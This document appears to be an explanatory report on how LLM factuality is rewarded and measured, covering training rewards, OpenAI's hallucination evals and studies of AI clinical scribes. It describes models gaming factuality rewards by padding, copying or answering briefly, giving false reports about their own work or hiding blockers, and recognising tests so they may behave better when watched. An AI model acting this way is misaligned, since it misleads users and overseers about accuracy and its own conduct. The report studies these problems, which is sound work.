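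| Answer | Share of true claims | λ = 0.1, μ = 0 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One safe sentence | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Nine true claims, one false | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| The same plus ten irrelevant claims | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The detail term lifts the full answer above the safe sentence, but the padded answer then scores highest. A relevance term with a weight of 0.1 is too small to reverse this. The full answer wins only when the detail weight is zero, and then narrowly. (It still beats the safe sentence because the 1 added to T hurts short answers most.)

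A team at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 7,000 artificial questions and tested it on six other question sets, one of which had served as the pattern for the training questions.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
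| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The judge gave its lowest rating to the version with the largest share of supported claims. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the last version in the table as their main model. It cut unsupported claims per answer from 22 to 11 without making the answers less detailed or relevant.

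A small Llama model judged relevance in training and GPT-4o judged it in the final tests, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned to score well with the training judge. But VeriScore supplied the factuality scores in both, and no human checked the answers.

Models can take other shortcuts when the grader compares an answer with supplied documents. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models exploit such rewards by copying from the source, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. Its remedy for truisms is to give no credit for a sentence that already follows from the question. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes rewarding the share of supported sentences in a model's reasoning, but adds this to a reward for the right final answer, so a model can't earn the full reward just by writing one safe sentence.

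### One contradiction, no reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) set the reward to 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Adding more facts to an answer therefore doesn't raise the reward.

On its own, this reward favours short answers even more strongly. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer about 60%, while "I don't know" always passes. A second term, the KL penalty, deducts points as the model drifts from its original behaviour, which keeps it from declining every question. When the penalty was weak, the model did produce very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty solved the problem.

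The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real user requests and compared their reward with two others.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | Average of ten skill tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality, scored by an LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
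| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the judge's score for general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so the model got little reward for accuracy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem with judges trained on human ratings. People tend to rate longer answers higher, so models pad their text with repetition and empty phrases.

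The contradiction reward cut biographies from 30 claims to 14, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, right answers fell from about 20% to 18% and wrong ones from 71% to 27%. When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten anything.

These are the best results of any method here that trains for long answers, with two reservations. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of the ten skill tests fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why those scores stayed stable. The grader also checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail that none of the retrieved pages mentions can pass.

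### Rewarding what the answer should contain

A 2026 method deals with brevity more directly, by giving the grader a checklist for each question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write lists of the points a good answer should cover. Their combined reward is

0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R

where G is 1 if every sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, C is the score for covering the checklist, and R is again a judge's preference. Off-topic facts don't raise C, and one unsupported sentence costs only half a point instead of everything.

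They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 requests. CL-bench, in the last column, is a separate test that played no part in training.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | CL-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 46% | 12.6% |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 9.0% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 15.9% |
| Combined | 27% | 50% | 13.6% |

Rewarding support alone produced answers that covered less and also did worse on the separate test. With a second model, an 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, the same reward cut coverage from 36% to 16% and the CL-bench score from 6.4% to 1.7%. Answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding the checklist alone produced many more claims, with far less support for them.

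The combined reward improved all three measures for both models, but Qwen3-4B's average gain in support was modest, and its results differed greatly between tasks. The share of fully supported answers rose from 44% to 58% when the model had a document to work from, but fell from about 10% to zero for biographies written from memory. A checklist encourages a model to cover a person's education and career whether or not it knows anything about them.

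### Do the gains survive an independent check?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods, including the one from Meta, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and ran the same tests on the resulting models. Apart from one small gain and one apparent gain that was an artefact, no method did significantly better than the original model.

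A method called FAITH, which learns from short reference answers, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, at 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model. This result was an artefact of brevity, as FAITH's biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims.

The result for Meta's method is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amatya and colleagues gave it a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small add-on to the model. They may have stopped too early. They also found that the method's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which they describe as a way for the model to exploit it. It isn't clear how far the trained model did so. After training, the share of its supported claims that were irrelevant fell from 12% to about 11% in biographies, but rose from 20% to 25% in answers to more general factual requests.

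More worryingly, the model got more short questions wrong after training with Meta's method, whose reward doesn't cover them. Before this training, it declined to answer 81% of a sample of SimpleQA questions and got 15% wrong. Afterward, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong. Rewarding supported claims in long answers doesn't reinforce saying "I don't know", and even this short training run seems to have made the model less likely to say it.

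Amatya and colleagues did not test the ternary reward, the confidence reward or the contradiction reward, so the evidence for those still comes from the people who proposed them. The results also depend heavily on the checker. When they checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

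## Errors in real ChatGPT conversations: OpenAI's factuality evals

The training experiments mostly used questions from existing test sets. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that could identify the user. These prompts cover what people ask about, but they have no reference answers, so OpenAI has a language model look up the facts online.

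### Counting wrong claims and wrong answers

In the method described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model answers a prompt typical of ChatGPT's traffic, with web browsing switched on. A second language model, the grader, picks out the factual claims in the answer, checks them on the web and notes minor and major errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error.

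Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, is 320 metres tall and stands in Lyon. Two of the three claims are wrong. The city is a major error, and the height, off by ten metres, is presumably a minor one. If the model had put the tower in Paris, the wrong height would still raise the first rate but not the second.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported these results for two reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, and two faster models, gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o:

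| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The last column helps show whether a model made fewer errors just by saying less. If the first column is a share of all claims pooled across answers, an average o3 answer had 8.8 claims, of which 1.1 were wrong, and an average gpt-5-thinking answer had 7.5, of which 0.3 were wrong. With o3's error rate, gpt-5-thinking's shorter answers would still have had almost 1.0 wrong claims each, so saying less explains only about a fifth of the drop in wrong claims per answer.

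Shorter answers explain more of the improvement in the faster models. GPT-4o made about 1.0 wrong claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.6, and they account for roughly two fifths of that drop. Without the last column, a reader could not tell how much of a drop comes from shorter answers. The column's weakness is that a model could raise the count by adding correct claims that nobody asked for.

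### How the grader's mistakes change the rate

A grader can miss a wrong claim or flag a correct one. Suppose a share r of the claims is wrong, the grader catches a share s of those, and it also flags a share f of the correct claims. The measured error rate is then

m = rs + (1 − r)f

When errors are rare, nearly all claims are correct, so a grader that flags even a small fraction f of the correct ones produces many false alarms. In the following example, the grader catches 90% of wrong claims and flags 3% of correct ones, and the newer model makes half as many errors as the older one.

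| Per 10,000 claims | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Correct claims flagged | 294 | 297 |
| Measured error rate | 4.7% | 3.9% |

False alarms outnumber real errors for both models. The measured rate is more than twice the true rate for the older model and nearly four times the true rate for the newer one. The true rate fell by half, but the measured rate fell by 18%.

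If the grader flags wrong claims more readily than correct ones, the false-alarm rate f can't be higher than the measured rate, so it is at most 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Even if every flag against gpt-5-thinking were a false alarm, about two thirds of the flags against o3 would still be real errors at the same f. False alarms that affect both models equally therefore can't explain the gap between them, and would mean that the true fall in errors was larger than the measured 65%.

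A grader whose accuracy differs between the two models is a bigger problem. Suppose the grader is closely related to gpt-5-thinking and makes many of the same factual mistakes, so that it misses half of gpt-5-thinking's errors but only a tenth of o3's. Leaving false alarms aside, the true error rates would be 14% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, a fall of 36%.

OpenAI doesn't name the grader it used on production prompts, but a second test in the same card offers some reassurance. It used two public sets of questions that call for long answers, LongFact and FActScore. The grader, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. Any beliefs the grader shared with a model would have favoured o3's own answers, yet OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3.

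OpenAI also had people check claims that the production grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a model can run more searches than a person with limited time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the inspectors knew which verdicts were the grader's.

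The 75% agreement rate is also hard to apply to ordinary traffic. If every claim was marked either right or wrong, each disagreement is a claim that only the grader or only the person flagged, so together they flagged at least 25% of the claims. The grader flags between 4.5% and 13% in ordinary answers, so the validation sample probably contained unusually many doubtful claims. Reporting s and f separately would make the validation more useful. So would having people read whole answers, because checking only extracted claims can't reveal errors in claims the grader never extracted.

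Some grading errors come from the evidence. A web page can be wrong or out of date, and a true but obscure claim may not appear on any page the grader finds. The choice of evidence can matter a lot, as it did when Amatya and colleagues switched from web search results to Wikipedia.

Removing personal details can also mislead a grader. If de-identification removes a name from the user's message, an answer that correctly uses the name can look invented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts on representative ChatGPT prompts, but OpenAI suspects that de-identification caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other.

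Rates from different system cards may not be comparable. Aigazine, a news site, reported figures from OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. In these figures, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, down from 4.5% in August, but 7.3% of its answers had a major error, about one and a half times the August rate. With about 7.5 claims per answer, a rate of 1.1% means that at most 8% of answers can contain any error, so nearly every error would have to be major. In August most were apparently minor. OpenAI had probably changed the grader, the prompts or the way it splits answers into claims. Comparing August's 4.5% with the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December would suggest that errors had fallen by 82%, but within the December figures the fall from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking is 27%.

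### Testing on conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

These two figures are compatible if the first means that the share of claims that are wrong fell by 23%. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, so that about 65% of its answers contained an error. If GPT-5.5 cut that chance to 7.7% but made 12 or 13 claims per answer, about 63% of its answers would contain an error. The improvement would help a user who asks for one fact much more than one who needs the whole answer to be right.

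OpenAI continued to use flagged conversations to evaluate the GPT-6 family (Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: whether an answer contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI reports the same pattern of improvement for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

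Error rates are much higher on flagged conversations than in ordinary use. Suppose a model is wrong half the time on 1,000 hard prompts and 2% of the time on 9,000 easy ones, which makes 680 wrong answers and an overall error rate of 6.8%. If users flag all 680 and OpenAI runs the same model on those prompts again, it will be wrong on about 37% of them. The rate rises because most of the flagged prompts are hard, not because the model has become worse.

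GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast, cheap model released on 26 October 2026, is an example of how easily people misread such rates. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI measured its factual error rate at low reasoning effort as 16.7%, down from 53.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also describes "a significant step up on factuality" over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. The percentages presumably come from the flagged conversations, the only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

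Blake concludes that 16.7% is "the floor, not the ceiling" for errors in production. If the figure does come from flagged conversations, this is backwards, because OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in production. The 69% fall is more informative than either error rate, but it applies to low reasoning effort, where OpenAI's gains on the other GPT-6 models were largest.

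Selecting prompts this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older and a newer model are each wrong in 5% of conversations, but one confuses dates and the other confuses medicines, so they rarely fail on the same prompt. If the test consists of prompts the older model failed, and that model repeats its mistakes, it will be wrong on nearly all of them, while the newer model will be wrong on about 5% or fewer. The newer model will appear at least 20 times better, although the two are equally reliable.

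Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is smaller in practice. It also depends on which models made the errors that users flagged, and OpenAI identifies them only as "prior models". If these were older than both models being compared, neither has a built-in disadvantage, though the one more like the older models will probably repeat more of their errors. Counting all errors is fairer than counting only repeats, because it includes the newer model's own mistakes. Adding conversations in which users had flagged the newer model's errors would make the comparison even fairer.

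Neither measure covers mistakes that users don't notice. People flag an error when they know the right answer or when the wrong one causes trouble. The hallucinations most likely to mislead someone, such as a plausible false date in an unfamiliar subject, will therefore rarely enter the test. A random sample of traffic, like the one behind the August 2025 figures, can capture these errors if the grader finds them.

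The GPT-6 measures also count answers rather than claims, so a model can improve its results by writing less. Shorter answers may have helped GPT-6 Sol. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, its answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it scored 53.2, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score to less detailed answers. Astra's answers on HealthBench were as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so brevity probably doesn't explain its improvement.

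The same caution applies to an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tuned to give shorter, more direct answers. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The article's summary gives this as 68% fewer factual errors, which is a different quantity. Reporting the number of correct claims per answer, as OpenAI did in 2025, would show how much of the drop came from shorter answers.

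### False reports about the model's own work

A grader can't verify a statement such as "I ran the tests and they all passed" with a web search; it needs a record of what the model did. OpenAI therefore tests separately for false reports about the model's own work. It classes these as deception, though for the user they are much like any other hallucination.

For GPT-5, OpenAI created tasks that a model could not complete. It removed an image the question was about, disabled the browsing tool, or gave the model a programming job without the necessary network access. In training, it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't finish. It then tested for deceptive responses in similar situations, as OpenAI reports:

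| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

On AbstentionBench, an outside test with a wider range of unanswerable questions, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The gains were largest where the test resembled the training. This is good evidence that rewarding honest failure worked, but that the effect only partly carried over to other situations.

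In 2026 OpenAI used a simpler test, in which the model gets a task that needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention the problem. For instance, a user who asked for today's exchange rate might get a figure from the model's memory with no warning that it could be months old. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%. OpenAI had reported a tenfold gap between the two before it slightly updated the test, so the exact ratio means little.

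The 77.8% is surprising after gpt-5-thinking's 11% a year earlier. The tests differ, and the newer one may be harder. Later models may also lack the honesty OpenAI trained into gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI ran the 2026 test without the standard instructions its products include to discourage such behaviour, so users of those products should see fewer failures.

A model could pass this test by adding "I was unable to search" to every answer. OpenAI could rule this out by mixing in tasks where the search tool works and counting how often the model falsely reports a failure.

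OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists a test called Blocker Deception alongside the broken search tool test. A blocker is an obstacle that stops the model from doing what the user asked, such as a missing file. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention blockers. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Developers need to rerun old tests on every new version because a failure they fixed can return.

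The improvement was smaller on realistic work. OpenAI took about 54,000 past Codex tasks from its own staff, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the final step in a simulation, and used a language model to flag misbehaviour. It flagged lower-severity problems in 19.5% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.6% for Astra, a fall of 30%. These flags cover more than false reports, but deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that declined. Programmers would probably notice an improvement closer to this 30% than to the near-disappearance of failures on the broken search test.

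### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. So the awareness Astra expressed in its reasoning doesn't explain its advantage.

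The models may also recognise tests without mentioning this in their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tested Astra for deception before its release, found written statements of test awareness in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

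Whether a model recognises a test matters more for false reports than for factual errors. Recognising a test doesn't give a model a fact it never learned, though it could make the model search or hedge more. Admitting that a tool failed requires no extra knowledge, so a model could easily do it in tests and not elsewhere.

### Better models, browsing or evals?

In the production test, where both models could browse the web, gpt-5-thinking made fewer factual errors than o3. It also made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on LongFact and FActScore when neither could browse, so web browsing doesn't explain the difference.

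Reasoning alone doesn't explain it either. o3 reasons before answering and GPT-4o doesn't, but they had almost the same share of wrong claims, 12.7% and 12.9%. In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model's share was 4.5% and the faster model's was 9.6%. Something else about GPT-5 seems to have made its reasoning more useful for getting facts right.

Greater knowledge is also an unlikely cause. On SimpleQA without web access, accuracy was 54% for o3 and 55% for gpt-5-thinking, and wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so it could miss gains in knowledge of common topics, but such gains were probably too small to cause a fivefold drop in errors.

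That leaves OpenAI's targeted training as the most likely main cause. OpenAI says that one focus of GPT-5's training was reducing factual hallucinations, especially on open-ended questions, and that it added evals for these. But it did not publish results for a version of GPT-5 without that training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. OpenAI also does not say whether the training used a grader like the one in the tests. If it did, some of the gain could come from exploiting the grader.

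Having an eval does not guarantee that a new model will make fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking even though it did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures. In the December 2025 figures that Aigazine reported, the share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, and the share of answers with major errors rose from 7.3% to 8.8%.

OpenAI reports stronger evidence on flattery than on factual errors. After GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, gpt-5-main's flattery score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI then compared the two models on live traffic and found flattery 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The GPT-5 card reports no such live comparison for factual errors.

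## Clinical notes: error criteria written by doctors

OpenAI's graders look for false claims in an answer. A medical note can also harm a patient by leaving something out, so an eval for notes needs a second criterion for omissions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used both criteria in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They studied the kind of note produced by an AI scribe, a tool that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft. The doctor should check the draft before signing it. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a London company that was revising the prompts in its own product.

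### What the doctors marked

The transcripts came mostly from PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock consultations between British doctors and actors. In each of 18 experiments, the researchers generated a note from each of 25 transcripts, nearly always with GPT-4 and a different prompt or workflow. Two doctors from a pool of 50 then compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

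The doctors graded an error as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. They classified 43% of hallucinations as fabrications and about 30% as negations, in which the note denies something clinically relevant. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or guessed at a cause. Wrong inferences also happen in real clinics; a clinician told TechTarget that the scribe recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

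In an invented example, a woman tells her doctor that she has had a cough and fever for four days, that penicillin once made her face swell, and that she works in a library. The doctor prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, for five days and asks her to come back if she is no better in a week. The scribe writes: "Cough and fever for four days. Doxycycline for five days. Chest X-ray requested. Return in a week if no better."

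| Error | Type | Grade | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray that nobody requested | Hallucination | Major | The patient waits for a scan that will never happen |
| Penicillin allergy missing | Omission | Major | Another doctor prescribes penicillin |
| Job missing | Omission | Minor | Probably none |

Counting only hallucinations would favour short notes, just as rewarding the share of true claims favoured short biographies. A note that reads "Cough and fever. Doxycycline." contains no hallucinations, but it omits the allergy and the follow-up. Counting only omissions would favour padding and guesses. Using both criteria still requires a limit on length, because a copy of the whole transcript would pass both and save the doctor no time.

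The 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues also has a risk table, adapted from the rules for medical devices, that combines how often an error occurs with the harm it could do. For example, omitting an allergy from one note in 25, when the mistake could kill a patient, would score 3 out of 5 for risk. So would an error that appears in more than 90% of notes and does negligible harm to one patient. A developer should not use that score alone to decide what to fix first.

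Grades of harm also need written rules. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details. Without a rubric, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric, agreement reached 0.66, although this comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

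### More omissions than the percentages suggest

Across all 18 experiments, Asgari and colleagues report that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, and that the notes omitted information from 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators, so counts per note are easier to compare.

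| | Total | Per note | Major | Major per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 0.4 | 84 | 0.2 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.8 | 286 | 0.6 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that 44% of hallucinations were major, against 17% of omissions, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but omissions were nine times as common, so the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A developer who wants safer notes therefore has at least as much reason to work on omissions.

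The 1.47% is an average over good prompts, rejected prompts and a set of notes that clinicians wrote, so it isn't an estimate of any product's error rate either. One rejected workflow produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

### Revisions that helped and revisions that hurt

The researchers used the errors from each experiment to decide what to try next. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes before and after three changes.

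| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New template and style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | Major: 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extract facts first, then write the note (3 to 5) | Major: 4 → 25; minor: 5 → 29 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Better instructions for notes with fixed fields (6 to 11) | All: 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 told the model that its decisions were "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. The prompt in experiment 8 dropped this warning and gave more specific instructions to record whether the patient had drug allergies, list each medicine with its dose and frequency, include important negative findings such as the absence of fever, and mark a problem's status as unknown if nobody had mentioned it. These rules describe what a good note contains, so it makes sense that omissions fell.

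Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but this revision changed the template, the opening instructions and the style rules together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, and it also did worse than the company's original prompt. A likely reason is that the model wrote the note from its own list of facts, so anything it missed or misread in the first step carried over into the note. The researchers dropped the approach before the safety assessment stage. In experiment 16, a new way of filling in templates also produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than experiment 8. Without the doctors' error counts, the company could easily have shipped either change as an improvement.

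The evidence for fewer hallucinations is much weaker than the evidence for fewer omissions. If the prompts in experiments 3 and 8 were equally prone to major hallucinations, five such hallucinations would still split four to one, or more unevenly, over a third of the time. A change from four to three is not meaningful evidence of a reduction. The falls in omissions are probably too large to be due to chance, although the drop from 61 to 0 started from an unusually bad prompt.

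### Did testing cause the improvement?

The researchers compared prompts on the same transcripts, using the same version of GPT-4 with the same settings, so the improvement can't be due to a newer model, as it might be for many of OpenAI's results. The revised prompts, which were guided by the doctors' findings, very probably reduced omissions on these 25 consultations. The study can't show how much the company would have improved the prompts without the annotations. An experienced doctor might have added the rule about allergies anyway.

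Asgari and colleagues used the same 25 transcripts to improve the prompts and to measure the result. They then singled out the two experiments with the fewest errors, so the same prompts would probably do worse on new patients than the final figures suggest. They could easily have checked this on the other 32 consultations in PriMock57. One experiment used American consultations from another dataset, ACI-Bench, but the researchers don't use it to show that the gains carried over. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, of which only two tested on data from outside institutions or populations and only one analysed the risk to patients.

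Some of the gain should carry over to other patients, because rules about allergies and doses are not specific to these transcripts. It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to other models. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that the same prompt gave different results on different models. A newer model might need fewer instructions, or might follow "be ultra-concise" so closely that it leaves out more.

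The criteria and transcripts could be reused with a new model. Tortus paid its annotators £5 per note, so two doctors reading 25 notes cost about £250, plus the senior clinician's time. That is a small price for checking a medical product before changing its model.

### Are the notes better than a doctor's?

Asgari and colleagues write that their revisions brought major errors below the rates reported for notes written by people. The human figures come from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). Five GPs checked doctors' notes on the 57 PriMock consultations and found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note.

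Those averages include errors of every severity. Experiment 8 had 0.4 major omissions per note but 3.4 in total, not far below the doctors' 3.9. Experiment 11 still looks better than the doctors when minor errors are counted, with 2.2 omissions and 0.1 hallucinations per note.

Even this comparison isn't fair, because the two studies counted errors differently. Moramarco and colleagues covered only the part of the note that records the patient's own account, and their GPs agreed poorly on what counted as an omission. A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes and found that the supposed errors in one were medical conclusions the doctor had drawn but not said aloud, which a doctor may properly record but a scribe could only guess.

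Experiment 17 offers a better comparison. Clinicians at Tortus wrote notes from the transcripts, and annotators marked them under the same rules as the model's notes. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. Since omissions are much more common than hallucinations, this result hardly supports a claim that the model beat people.

In a later study, the Veterans Health Administration compared 11 commercial AI scribes with 18 clinicians on recordings of standardised visits, and the scribes' notes were consistently of lower quality, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. The raters scored overall quality, so a scribe could score badly without inventing anything.

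### Automatic graders that miss omissions

Asgari and colleagues think human annotation is too expensive to continue at scale and suggest that LLM judges do the first screening. Before relying on a judge, a developer needs to know which errors it can detect. EvalSense, a free tool from NHS England, helps by recommending graders for a given task and then testing them on deliberately damaged text.

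*EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) demonstrated it on 120 consultations from ACI-Bench. A model produced three altered versions of each note: one reworded without changing the meaning, one with small changes to facts such as test results, and one with large changes. A good grader should give lower scores as the changes get worse. The table gives the average correlation between each grader's scores and the correct order.

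| Grader | How it works | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-Eval with Gemma 3 27B | A language model scores the note against written instructions | 0.999 |
| BERTScore | Compares the meaning of words with those in a reference note | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-2 | Counts word pairs shared with a reference note | 0.049 |

Changing the grader can reverse a hospital's choice of model. Dejl and Pearson also compared six models at writing notes. Llama 3.1 8B came first on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and last on all six versions of G-Eval, which were better graders.

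Reference notes are also a poor answer key. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench against their transcripts, and every one had at least one material discrepancy. Most of the discrepancies in the PriMock57 notes were missing facts.

However, the EvalSense test has a serious gap. Its instructions for damaging a note involve changing facts but never deleting them, so a grader could score 0.999 without being able to detect an omission. Fox and colleagues tested for this weakness with 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5. G-Eval scored 0.89 on added or altered facts and 0.57 on missing ones. Eight simpler judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing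 ones. Their G-Eval ran on a different model from the one in EvalSense, but the weakness also appeared when they switched two of the simpler judges to another family of models.

A judge can compare an invented X-ray with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no sentence in the note to check. Rewording the prompt and taking several votes did not produce a usable detector for omissions. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the sound ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. A similar workflow made Tortus's notes worse, which is a good reason to test a method separately for writing and for grading.

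A developer who tuned a scribe against an ordinary LLM judge would therefore be in nearly the same position as one who counted only hallucinations.

### Errors in scribes that clinics use

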